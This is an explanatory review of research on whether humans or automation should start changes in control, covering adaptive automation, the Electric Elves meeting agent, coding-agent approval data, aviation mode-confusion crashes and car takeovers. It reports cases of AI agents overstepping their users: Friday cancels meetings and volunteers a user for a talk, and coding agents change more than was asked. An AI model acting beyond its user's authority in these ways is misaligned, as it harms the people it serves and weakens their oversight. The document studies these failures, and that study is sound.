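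System initiation increased efficiency and reduced workload, while human initiation increased awareness of the situation, measured by how aware participants felt. People who decide when to take over may feel better informed partly because they feel in charge. Bailey and colleagues instead tested what participants could remember, and found no reliable difference between the button and the brain-based system.

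The experiment had no mixed condition, so it can't show whether a team could have both benefits. An operator who knows that the robot will step in might watch less closely and lose the awareness that comes with human initiation. Or the operator and robot might keep undoing each other's changes, as in Birmingham.

### What the reviews conclude

Calhoun's 2021 review leans towards human initiation. The advantages it reports are in workload, task performance and people's preferences, according to the National Academies.

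The 2025 experiment had the opposite results on the first two. One experiment does not overturn a review, but there are so few comparisons that each new one can change the overall result. A review's conclusions also depend on which systems researchers built. If many of those systems had poor triggers, human initiation would do better in most comparisons, even if a better trigger could have outperformed it.

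In 2022 the National Academies judged that researchers still needed to study the relative advantages and disadvantages of changes made by people and by automation. Their research objectives include finding out who should activate a change in the level of automation, and when and how. They also cite a recommendation by Miller and colleagues that a mixture of the two may be best, depending on the operator's workload, the competence available and how predictable the automation is.

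*Teaming with Technology* combines the results of 35 studies. It reports that, compared with fixed automation or manual control, automation whose level can change reduces workload by about half a standard deviation and improves performance by about a third of a standard deviation. These averages include both changes started by people and changes started by systems, so they support changing the allocation during a task but don't show who should start the change.

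### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the quality of the systems compared. A trigger can respond to the wrong thing, as Chiou's switcher did when an operator slowed down to read a sign. In Hardin and Goodrich's simulation, a person's judgement that an item belonged to someone missing triggered a close search. That judgement justifies sending robots to a place much better than a drop in speed justifies taking control from a driver.

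*Teaming with Technology* reports that triggers based on the operator's state bring the largest benefits, those based on events bring smaller ones, and those based on performance bring the smallest and least consistent. Sauer's results for events and performance fit this ranking, but it fits less well with Bailey's finding that a schedule based on another student's brain signals worked about as well as one based on the student's own.

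The quality of the controls matters just as much for human initiation. Bailey's button gave only ten seconds of help at a time, and Hardin and Goodrich's supervisors had trouble finding idle robots on their screens. Better controls might have reduced the drawbacks of human initiation in both experiments without letting the system initiate changes.

The arrangements also differ in what happens while the operator is busy. A team of 200 robots can lose the work of 36 and still make progress, but the same delay stops all work if there is only one robot and it has to wait for instructions. Hardin and Goodrich write that mixed initiative works well in large teams only if the robots can make progress without human input. This ability would also help under human initiation. In the valley, an operator on the radio loses less search time if the drones keep searching their current sectors until they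 get new ones.

A high workload leaves operators less able to start changes, which favours system initiation. But an arrangement can also lower workload simply by keeping a task automated for longer. The National Academies cite research by Kaber and Endsley in which the share of time under automation mainly affected workload, while the level of automation mainly affected people's awareness of the situation. If operators use automation less than a system would, a difference in workload may reflect how long the task was automated rather than who initiated the changes.

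Bailey's copied schedules avoid this problem because both students in a pair had the same amount of automation. Few of the other comparisons have such a control. Researchers could also reverse the method and give one operator the schedule another had chosen, to test whether people benefit from choosing when to get help or just from getting it at sensible times. Bailey's second experiment did this with the ten-second button, but not with a switch that operators could leave on.

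Training could favour either human or system initiation. Operators who start changes themselves have to learn when a change will help, while those whose system starts them have to learn what it is likely to do. Chiou and colleagues found that people were still slower than an expert after more than an hour of practice with variable autonomy. Experiments with short training therefore partly measure how quickly people learn an arrangement. Operators who have used the same equipment for years may get different results, particularly if they settle on one level of autonomy, as most people did in the five pooled experiments on switching.

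Which form of initiation does best also depends on what researchers measure. In the wilderness search, system initiation was best for covering ground, mixed initiative had the highest calculated chance of success, and human initiation tied with mixed initiative on the number of people found. The number found would matter most to the families of the missing people. Workload might deserve more weight in a job that lasts all day. Bailey and colleagues suggest that lower workload might improve performance over periods longer than their 45 minutes of trials. Sauer's four-hour session produced no clear winner on performance, though it tested different triggers and a different task.

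None of these experiments tested the emergencies that provide the strongest argument for system initiation. The participants were awake, at their controls and able to act, unlike the unconscious F-16 pilot over Arizona. A small average advantage for human initiation in such conditions would not justify removing the automatic pull-up. The operator's responsibility would also remain an argument for human initiation even if system initiation had a small advantage.

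## How changes in control disrupt people's plans

Most experiments on who should start a change in control measured how well an operator and a machine did a task together, but a change can also disrupt the plans of people who had no part in it. A ground crew may have to wait while a drone waits for orders, or may set out for a sector the drone has already left if it moves on by itself. A well-documented case of such disruption comes from an office in California, where software agents managed the staff's meetings.

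### Electric Elves and its five-minute limit

Between June and December 2000, ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California used Electric Elves, a system that gave each of them a personal software agent named Friday. Five to ten of these agents usually ran around the clock, along with a few shared ones. Friday could reschedule its user's meetings, volunteer the user to give a talk, order lunch and post the user's location on a web page. It contacted the user through a workstation, a handheld computer or a mobile phone.

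Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually had better information than Friday, which had little to go on beyond location readings. But constant questions from Friday would have annoyed the user, and the other attendees had to wait in the meeting room until Friday got an answer. Postponing a meeting needlessly also disrupted their schedules.

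When a decision came up, the first version of Friday recorded roughly a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether they wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program turned the answers into two decision trees, or branching sets of rules. One tree determined the action, and the other determined whether Friday or the user should decide.

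Early tests were promising, but whenever the rules gave a decision to the user, Friday waited indefinitely for a reply, which delayed colleagues who had already gathered for a meeting. The researchers therefore had Friday make the decision itself if the user hadn't answered within five minutes. Once this version was running day and night, it produced several failures that Scerri and colleagues call dramatic.

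| What Friday did | Cause |
|---|---|
| Cancelled a meeting between its user and the division director | It had drawn too broad a rule from its training examples |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | The time limit forced it to choose, and it chose wrongly |
| Postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | It correctly followed a learned rule that ignored the nuisance to the other attendees |
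| Volunteered its user for a talk he didn't want to give | It had generalised from a few examples, and acted on the result when time ran out |

Friday had tried both of the usual responses to silence, and both had failed. Continuing to wait wasted colleagues' time, and acting without an answer meant making decisions it was bad at. It also used the same time limit for every decision, however much harm a mistake could do.

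The 50 postponements had a different cause. Each was a minor inconvenience, and a rule based only on the next five minutes could allow each one. Friday had learned from its own user's answers, but the delays mostly inconvenienced other people.

Letting only users start changes would have prevented all four failures, but it would not have solved the problem Friday was meant to solve. A researcher delayed across town would have had to remember to tell everyone, and colleagues would have waited whenever the researcher forgot.

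### Asking, acting and buying time

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a *transfer-of-control strategy*. This is a sequence of steps, planned in advance, that continues only until somebody makes the decision. Some steps pass the decision to a person or an agent, often for a limited time. Others change the team's arrangements so that the decision can wait. For a meeting, a strategy might be:

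1. Ask the user whether they will be on time.
2. If no answer comes, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes and tell the other attendees.
3. Ask the user again.
4. If there is still no answer, decide without the user.

If the user answers at the first step, the later steps never happen. Postponing is disruptive, but colleagues who know the new time can do something else in the meantime. Postponing also lets the agent consult someone who knows more but may not reply quickly. Relying on that person might be too risky if the agent couldn't take the decision back.

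The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision would be, how soon each is likely to respond, how fast the cost of waiting grows, and what it costs to change the arrangements. Scerri and colleagues combine these in a formula for expected utility. For a strategy that makes no change to the schedule, it is:

*EU* = ∫ *P*(*t*) × [*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] *dt*

Here *P*(*t*) is the probability density of a decision at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the expected quality of a decision by whoever has control then, and *W*(*t*) is the penalty for waiting until then. The integral adds up the results for every moment at which the decision might come. If the agent postpones the meeting, the formula subtracts a penalty for the postponement and then calculates the waiting penalty as if less time had passed.

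Suppose the agent asks the user and will decide by itself at time *T* if it has had no reply. The formula becomes:

*EU*(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) × [*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] *dt* + *S*(*T*) × [*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)]

*Q*ₕ is the quality of the human's decision, *Q*ₐ is the quality of the agent's, and *S*(*T*) is the chance that the human hasn't replied by *T*. The integral covers cases where the human replies in time, and the remaining term covers cases where the agent has to decide.

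### How long an agent should wait

The formula leads to a simple rule for choosing *T*. If the agent waits a moment longer, it may get the user's better decision, but its colleagues certainly wait a moment longer too. When the user is equally likely to reply at any moment, at an average rate *r*, differentiating the formula and setting the result to zero gives:

*W*′(*T*) = *r* × (*Q*ₕ − *Q*ₐ)

The marginal cost of waiting, *W*′(*T*), is how fast the cost is rising at time *T*. The agent should therefore wait until it equals the response rate times the gap in decision quality.

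Scerri and colleagues estimated that users at their workstations took five minutes to reply on average, which is a rate of 0.2 a minute. Suppose also that the user's decision is better by 4 units, and that waiting *t* minutes costs 0.05*t*² units. These two figures are invented. The marginal cost is then 0.1*t*, and the rule gives:

0.1*T* = 0.2 × 4, so *T* = 8 minutes

The user has about an 80% chance of replying within eight minutes, and waiting up to that long gains 2.0 units on average compared with deciding at once. Friday's original five-minute limit would have gained 1.9, so it was nearly ideal for this decision. If the gap were only 1, Friday should wait up to two minutes. If it were 20, as it might be for a meeting with the director, Friday should wait up to 40 minutes.

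Few people will sit in a meeting room for 40 minutes, so it can help to buy time. In the example with a gap of 4, Friday could postpone the meeting by five minutes after waiting for eight. The added harm from waiting would drop from 0.8 to 0.3 units a minute, and Friday could wait five minutes more. That extra time is worth about 0.9 units, so postponing is worthwhile if it harms the attendees by less than that. According to Scerri and colleagues, postponing helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate. A user who is very unlikely to reply won't do so in the extra time, and one who replies promptly doesn't need it.

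The rule also depends on each extra minute of waiting doing more harm than the last. If every minute does the same harm and the user is always equally likely to reply, waiting is as worthwhile after an hour as it was at the start, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting.

A wrong estimate of the response rate can make asking worse than not asking. Users whom Friday contacted on a handheld computer took an hour to reply on average, not five minutes. The table uses the same invented costs to show what happens if the agent confuses these two response times. The last two columns compare the result with that of deciding at once.

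| Average reply time the agent assumes | True average | How long it waits | Chance of a reply | Gain or loss | Best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 80% | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| 5 minutes | 1 hour | 8 minutes | 12% | −2.4 | +0.02 |
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 40 seconds | 12% | +0.5 | +2.0 |

An agent that wrongly infers that its user is at their desk keeps everyone waiting for an answer that will probably not come in time. Wrongly inferring that the user is away does less harm in this example, because the agent only stops waiting for someone who would soon have replied.

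A user's silence is evidence about where they are, which a fixed estimate of the response rate doesn't account for. Suppose the agent initially thinks its user is equally likely to be at the workstation or to have only the handheld. Each minute without a reply makes the handheld more likely, so the agent should expect a lower response rate. With the same costs, it should stop waiting after about three and a quarter minutes.

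### Choosing a strategy for each meeting

A rule this simple can't handle a user who moves between rooms while the meeting gets closer. Scerri and colleagues therefore used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model for planning a series of actions with uncertain results. The model lists the situations, or states, that could arise. For each state, it gives the possible actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the reward or penalty. A standard algorithm finds the best action for every state, taking into account what may happen afterwards.

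The model's state for each meeting included the time, the user's location, any reply from the user, and whether the meeting had already moved. Friday could ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce whether the user would attend. Each meeting had about 2,800 states, mostly because the model divided time finely. The model rewarded the value of the meeting and of the user's presence. It penalized colleagues' waiting time, each change of schedule, and each message to the user, with a larger penalty for messages to a phone than to a workstation.

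The model addressed the earlier failures. It heavily penalized unjustified cancellations, so Friday asked before cancelling. Friday could also postpone a meeting to give the user time to answer, whereas before it had to decide after five minutes. The penalty grew with each postponement of the same meeting, and the model ruled out a fourth, so Friday preferred one long delay to many short ones.

When Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for rescheduling in the model, Friday asked the user most often at intermediate penalties. At low penalties it could postpone meetings without much risk, and at very high ones it could safely decide against postponing. Raising the value placed on colleagues' time had a similar effect, but for a different reason. When that value was high, Friday acted alone because it could not risk waiting for a reply, even though its own decisions were poor.

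Some users wanted to limit what Friday could decide, so the researchers let them set constraints that forbade or required an action or a state. Several users forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. A user could also forbid it from acting on its own five minutes before a meeting if it had already told colleagues whether the user was coming.

The planning program applied these constraints before it looked for the best strategy. It also removed any action that might lead to a forbidden state later. If instructions conflicted, a ban took priority over a requirement, and the program could notify the user.

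The ten different constraints that users set together eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 states in one version of the model. A great many strategies were still possible, and no user was able or willing to supply all ten constraints. The constraints are a form of human initiation in advance, like Myers and Morley's permission rules, but here they limited a system that started most changes itself.

### Seven months of meetings

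Friday monitored nearly 700 meetings over the seven months. Most users had about half of their meetings postponed or cancelled, and for most users Friday made at least half of these changes on its own. The group sent very few emails about late arrivals, because the agents told the other attendees. Friday also chose the speaker for five of seven research talks by collecting bids from the group's agents. People chose the other two speakers, in unusual circumstances such as a first-time visitor.

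Scerri and colleagues report that the repaired version never repeated the serious mistakes. Its remaining errors were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. They also found that Friday used different strategies for different meetings, as their formula predicted. The table gives the utilities they calculated for some of these.

| Meeting and user's location | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
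|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses result from assuming that the penalty for waiting rises exponentially, so their size means little. The other columns are more informative. Asking the user was well worth it before a small meeting, but had no benefit before a large one if the user was away. Postponing the large meeting made things worse.

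More complicated strategies were not always better. The choice of speaker varied so little from week to week that three lines of code could close the bidding at nearly the same time as the Markov decision process. In a separate test with randomly generated teams, the best strategy transferred control more than once in about 70% of cases. When waiting did very little harm, it was usually best to give the decision to the most capable party and not transfer it again.

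The evidence from the office is limited. Several of the ten users had helped build the system. The researchers changed the whole decision method at once, so the evidence doesn't show how much each part of the repair contributed. They also didn't compare Friday with a version in which only users could start changes. The model handled one decision at a time, although a user with five questions waiting is less likely to answer any of them promptly. It also treated every user reply as correct.

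The repair also created a new disruption. Friday was supposed to adapt to users' plans, but some users began arriving a minute or two early to keep it from treating them as late and postponing the meeting.

### How often coding agents ask and users interrupt

Friday's questions interrupted people, so the model penalized every message, much as Horvitz's rule does. Agents built on language models now raise the same problem on a far larger scale. The best data concern coding agents, which edit files and run commands to carry out a programmer's instructions. The agent can hand control to the user by stopping to ask a question, and the user can take control by interrupting the agent.

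Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving any of its actions in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users.

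Anthropic's explanation is that users gradually stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. This resembles the change from management by permission to management by exception. Management by exception works only if the user is still watching.

The agent also initiated transfers of control. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were requests for approval. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply technical information it lacked (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude sorted the reasons into categories, and Anthropic accepts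 that the agent may have asked unnecessary questions or stopped at the wrong moments.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, collected almost 18,000 sessions with several coding agents from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. The paper notes that the agent stopped much less often than Anthropic had reported.

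In Anthropic's data, the system starts more of these transfers than the human when the work is hard, while in Baumann's data the human starts more of them overall. Some of this disagreement may arise because the two sources cover different people. Baumann's programmers were early adopters working on public projects, while Anthropic's figures covered its whole user base, including companies' private work.

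In Baumann's data, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts, which is much higher than both earlier figures. By then the agent had already finished, and the user had to deal with the result. A question from the agent beforehand might have prevented some of these problems, though the logs can't show how many. People often realize what they want only after seeing a result they don't like, and a question wouldn't have helped in those cases.

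Programmers seem to want coding agents to check in at the points where the agents tend to go wrong. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. The most common reason for intervening, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. About half intervened when it changed more than they had asked for. Sixty-five percent wanted the agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous.

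A single rule for all users would fit these preferences badly. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. The Electric Elves group had found something similar when its members asked to set their own constraints.

### When people approve without looking

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or open a file. This is nominally negotiated control, but users approve most requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

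Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore also paid for an experiment with 1,053 testers who used the agent on practice projects. In each session, the experimenters changed the text of one permission request to describe a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

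The testers risked nothing of their own, so people working on their own projects may be more careful. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people tire of approving actions, but wants more independent evidence that the automated check resists malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

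Independent studies support the finding about people, if not the exact numbers. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so care in reviewing code did not carry over to approving actions. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

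*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. For example, a request to run a short script can look routine without showing what the script will do to the user's files.

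An approval may therefore be weak evidence of what a user wants. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure, so repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue more than trust. An agent that learned from such approvals could make the same kind of mistake as Friday, which drew broad rules from a few of its user's answers. The agent would also have worse evidence than Friday, which asked users directly which decisions it could make alone.

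Permissions that users set in advance avoid some of these interruptions. But in an analysis of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Michael and Roesner warn that such a permission may not fit a later situation. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required. A rule against doing too much is much harder to write than a ban on lunchtime meetings, which is easy to state because the agent can check the time.

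### Asking fewer and better questions

If people stop reading requests because there are too many, a designer can limit the number. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested such a limit in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), using eight language models doing customer-service tasks. The simulated customers revealed some of their wishes only when the agent asked. Some agents could ask any number of questions, and others could ask at most one, two or three.

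Zhang and colleagues measured the burden on the customer as well as success at the task. Each question added one unit of burden, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking. For example, there is no point asking a customer with only one order to confirm which order they mean. A language model scored the questions. When human judges compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, they agreed with the scores 75% of the time about which took more effort.

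The budgets reduced the burden on the customer by 36% to 73%, and the agents still earned 86% to 94% of the reward they had earned without a limit, so most of the questions they gave up had added little reward. Checking each proposed question against a record of the customer's earlier answers reduced the burden by another 13% and slightly lowered the reward.

But a question budget can fail in the same way as Friday's time limit. Once an agent has used its last question, it must continue without help, even if the next decision is the one it most needed to ask about. The cost measure also omits time spent waiting, and the simulated customers were always available to answer. An agent in an office would need to know whether a question is worth asking and whether anybody is there to answer it.

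## Whether people can predict and notice changes the system makes

A system that changes its own autonomy without asking doesn't interrupt anyone, but the people who work with it have to keep track of what it is doing. They may not know that a change is coming, that it has happened, or what the machine will do next, and knowing one doesn't guarantee knowing the others. In the valley, an operator might get ten seconds' warning that a drone will start choosing its own sectors, then answer the phone and miss the change. Another operator might see on the screen that the drone is choosing for itself but not know where it will go.

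A machine's *mode* is the setting that determines how it behaves. In *mode confusion*, a person is mistaken about which mode the machine is in or what that mode does. An *automation surprise* occurs when the machine then behaves in a way the person didn't expect. According to Inagaki, surprised operators ask what the automation is doing now, why it did that, and what it will do next.

A missed change can mislead someone even if the machine's behaviour looks harmless. Feigh and colleagues describe a program that manages soldiers' messages. It normally delivers each message as it arrives, but when a soldier is overloaded, it sorts the messages and waits for the soldier to ask for them. A soldier who missed the change could take the silence to mean that nobody had written.

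### Why a better trigger can be harder to predict

The drone's thirty-second rule is crude, but an operator with a watch can predict when the drone will switch. A rule that also used the battery level, the fog, the other drones' positions and the operator's workload could time the switches better, but to predict them the operator would need to know all these values and how the rule combines them. Even ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways.

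Inagaki explains how this leads to surprises. Suppose the system responds differently to two conditions, A and A*, that differ only slightly. If the operator thinks A has occurred but the software has detected A*, the machine follows its rule correctly and still does something the operator didn't expect. The operator may then come to distrust it. Learned rules are also hard to predict because they can change from one week to the next. The rules learned by Friday, the software assistant in Electric Elves, changed this way without any warning to its users.

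Changes are even harder to predict when the trigger responds to the operator. Suppose software measures workload on a scale from 0 to 100, and chooses the drones' sectors whenever the reading is above 70. The operator's reading is 75, and 15 points of that come from choosing sectors. When the software takes over the task, the reading falls to 60, so the software hands it back. The reading returns to 75, and the cycle repeats for as long as the radio traffic lasts. An operator who wants to keep the task might work faster to show that they can cope, which could raise the reading and trigger another takeover.

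Slow measurements make such a loop worse. Bailey's index of engagement covered the previous 20 seconds of brain activity, so it still partly reflected the old allocation for some time after a switch.

Some evidence suggests that rapid switching does harm. In an experiment that Inagaki cites, Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. An earlier experiment with a flight management task found no such disruption. The switches in the tracking experiment followed a fixed schedule, so it didn't test a loop in which operator and system react to each other.

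### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The first officer was flying under the captain's supervision while a third pilot observed.

The autopilot was steering the aircraft, and a separate system, the autothrottle, was controlling engine thrust. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The autopilot in use relied on the right one and the autothrottle on the left one. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) gives this sequence:

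1. During the descent, the left altimeter showed a height of −8 feet while the aircraft was still thousands of feet up. The altimeter system classed the reading as valid, so the autothrottle didn't change to the right altimeter. The false height appeared on the captain's display, and a landing gear warning sounded several times.
2. Shortly after 10:24, the aircraft lined up with the runway at 2,000 feet, above the normal descent path. The crew selected a descent of 1,400 feet per minute to reach the path from above. The autothrottle then switched to "retard flare", a mode meant for the last 27 feet before touchdown, and moved the thrust levers to idle.
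3. The pilots' displays showed the word "RETARD". The crew wanted the aircraft to descend and slow down, and it did both.
4. At 10:25:23, at about 750 feet, the speed fell below the 144 knots that the crew had selected. The autothrottle kept the engines at idle, while the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the descent path. The crew were going through the landing checklist.
5. At 10:25:47, at about 460 feet, the control columns shook to warn that the wings would soon lose lift. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the autothrottle pulled them back. The captain took over, and three seconds after the warning began, one of the pilots switched off the autothrottle with the levers still at idle.
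6. Nine seconds after the warning began, the levers went fully forward. By then the aircraft had stalled with about 350 feet left. Recovering from a stall takes 500 to 800 feet.

The crew had no warning of the change, no clear sign of it, and no good way to predict what would follow. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the Board, found that the manuals and training didn't tell pilots that the autothrottle always used the left altimeter. Another 737 mode, "retard descent", looks the same as "retard flare" on that display. In retard descent, the system normally goes on to maintain the selected speed, and pilots can push the levers forward by hand. In retard flare, it does not maintain the speed, and it pulls the levers back if a pilot moves them.

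Dekker stresses that the crew had to notice something that didn't happen. For about 70 seconds they wanted idle thrust, and after that the only cue in the aircraft's behaviour was that it didn't stop slowing down. Dekker therefore criticises the manufacturer's advice after the accident, which was in effect to watch the automation more closely and intervene earlier.

The Dutch Safety Board puts more weight on the crew's actions. Besides the faulty altimeter, it blames the crew's failure to monitor the aircraft's speed and pitch and their incorrect response to the stall warning. The airline's procedures also required the crew to abandon the approach at 1,000 feet, because they hadn't finished preparing to land. Simulator tests showed that full thrust immediately after the warning could have saved the flight.

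The system initiated the switch to retard flare. The crew's choice of descent met one of the conditions for the switch, but they hadn't asked for a landing mode. Requiring their permission might have prevented the accident, since a crew at almost 2,000 feet would hardly agree to start touching down. In a normal landing, though, an aircraft at 144 knots descends the last 27 feet in about two seconds, which is too little time to ask the crew for permission, so system initiation suits that task. The bigger design faults were a trigger that relied on one unchecked altimeter and a display that didn't distinguish between two very different modes.

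### Changes that people make themselves

Pilots can also miss a change they caused. In 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, crashed while landing at San Francisco. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the pilot selected a mode to descend faster, but it made the aircraft start to climb. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle in a mode called "HOLD", in which it doesn't control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noted the change.

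In its full report, *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01*, the NTSB attributes the pilot's mistake to a faulty understanding of how the autopilot and autothrottle interact. Its main findings on the cause concern how the crew handled and monitored the approach. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB also lists among the contributing factors the complexity of these systems and poor descriptions of them in the manuals and training.

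People may not check a change even when they initiated it themselves. Dekker cites a study by Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens (2001) that recorded whether pilots looked at the cockpit's mode display when the mode changed. The display puts a box around the new mode for about ten seconds.

| Type of change | Pilots hadn't looked while the box was showing | Pilots still hadn't looked after 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
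| Made by the pilot | 53% | 32% |
| Automatic and expected | 45% | 29% |
| Automatic and unexpected | 62% | 40% |

Pilots checked the display most often after automatic changes they expected, slightly less often after changes they made themselves, and least often after automatic changes they didn't expect. This is unfortunate, because a pilot who doesn't expect a change has the most to learn from the display.

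Pilots who change a mode themselves may see no need to check the result. In another study that Dekker cites, Björklund and colleagues (2006) tracked both pilots' eyes on 12 flights and found that neither pilot looked at the mode display after about 40% of 512 mode changes. When pilots changed modes by hand, they seemed to rely more on the panel they had used to select the mode. That panel shows what the pilot has asked for, which may differ from what the automation is doing.

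Operators may also forget a change they made earlier. Before a break, an operator might set the drones to choose their own sectors, then come back and wait for a prompt to assign them. The eye-tracking studies don't show how common this is, because they didn't record what pilots remembered.

Knowing which mode a system is in isn't always enough. Inagaki describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya, Japan, in which the pilot had accidentally told the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. The pilot knew which mode the autopilot was in but didn't follow the right procedure to cancel it. When the pilot pushed the nose down to land, the autopilot applied more force in the opposite direction.

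### When the car asks the driver to take over

In automated driving, dangerous transfers of control often go from the car to the driver. Some cars can drive themselves in limited conditions while the driver reads or works. When the car approaches a situation it can't handle, it issues a *takeover request*, a warning that the driver must resume control. The *time budget* is the time between the warning and the point at which the driver must be in control.

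*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites one review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over when asked, and another of 189 studies on how to design the warning. Experiments from 2012 and 2013 had already shown that drivers often make mistakes when they have little time to take over. Speed is only part of a good takeover, because a driver can grab the wheel before working out what the surrounding traffic is doing.

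Researchers typically discuss budgets of 10 to 30 seconds for drivers who are doing something else. To give that much notice, the car must recognise the problem a long way ahead:

| Notice | Distance travelled at 60 km/h | Distance travelled at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 167 metres | 361 metres |
| 30 seconds | 500 metres | 1,083 metres |

Designers can give drivers more notice before they must take over by limiting the car's speed or where it may drive itself. A Mercedes-Benz system announced in 2021 gave ten seconds' notice, but worked only on certain motorway sections and at up to 60 km/h. In a city, designers can't easily predict how much notice a driver will get, because a pedestrian may step into the road at any moment.

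Drivers miss some requests to take back control or respond too late. De Winter and colleagues cite many simulator studies in which some drivers couldn't do so in time. The car may also fail without issuing a request, because it hasn't detected the fault. In a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, the sensors failed just before a curve. Every participant whose car had been driving itself went off the road, while those who had been steering with the automation's help stayed in their lane.

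That experiment combined an unlucky moment with a total sensor failure, so it is weak evidence of how often such accidents would happen. However, in a study by Kim and colleagues (2022), drivers of commercially available cars reported silent failures and felt comfortable doing other things while the automation was on. Most of this evidence comes from simulators, and all of it dates from 2022 or earlier, so it can't show how often drivers of the newest cars miss a request.

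### Switching control or sharing it

The drivers who stayed on the road in Flemisch's experiment were using *shared control*, in which a person and a machine perform the same task at the same time. Under *traded control*, they take turns. In a common form of shared control in cars, a motor gently pushes the steering wheel towards the path the software has calculated. The driver feels the push and can follow it or steer against it.

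De Winter and colleagues present the disagreement as a debate, based on sessions they held for students over ten years. David Abbink argues for shared control as long as drivers remain responsible when the automation fails. In his view, a driver who feels the steering forces all the time learns what the automation can do, keeps practising, can respond quickly to a fault, and has no sudden handover to miss.

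Joost de Winter replies that shared control still allows human error and gains little in return. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road strayed an average of 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane with guidance and 8.7 centimetres without it. They also drove faster with guidance, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which may cancel out some of the safety benefit. And if the driver tries to change lanes while the software is steering to stay in the lane, the two push against each other, much as the operator and the switcher competed for control in Birmingham.

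Shared control can cause mode confusion too. A driver who follows the software's path closely feels almost no force, so they can't tell by touch whether the system is on. De Winter notes that one commercial system also needed status lights and warnings.

De Winter's strongest numbers come from a simulated emergency in which the car had to steer around a pedestrian. He used the results to estimate collisions in 1,000 emergencies, assuming that the automation steers correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. He estimated 10 collisions with fully automatic steering, 55 with shared control and strong guidance, and 228 with shared control and weak guidance. The estimate leaves out cases where the system swerves for a pedestrian who isn't there, which could be much more numerous because ordinary driving is so much more common than emergencies.

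Bastiaan Petermeijer, who judges the debate, accuses both colleagues of picking convenient results. In a test-track study he worked on, the same software guided a car uncomfortably close to a parked car under both traded and shared control. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. With shared control, which they preferred, they could correct the path and keep the automation on, but had to push against the wheel.

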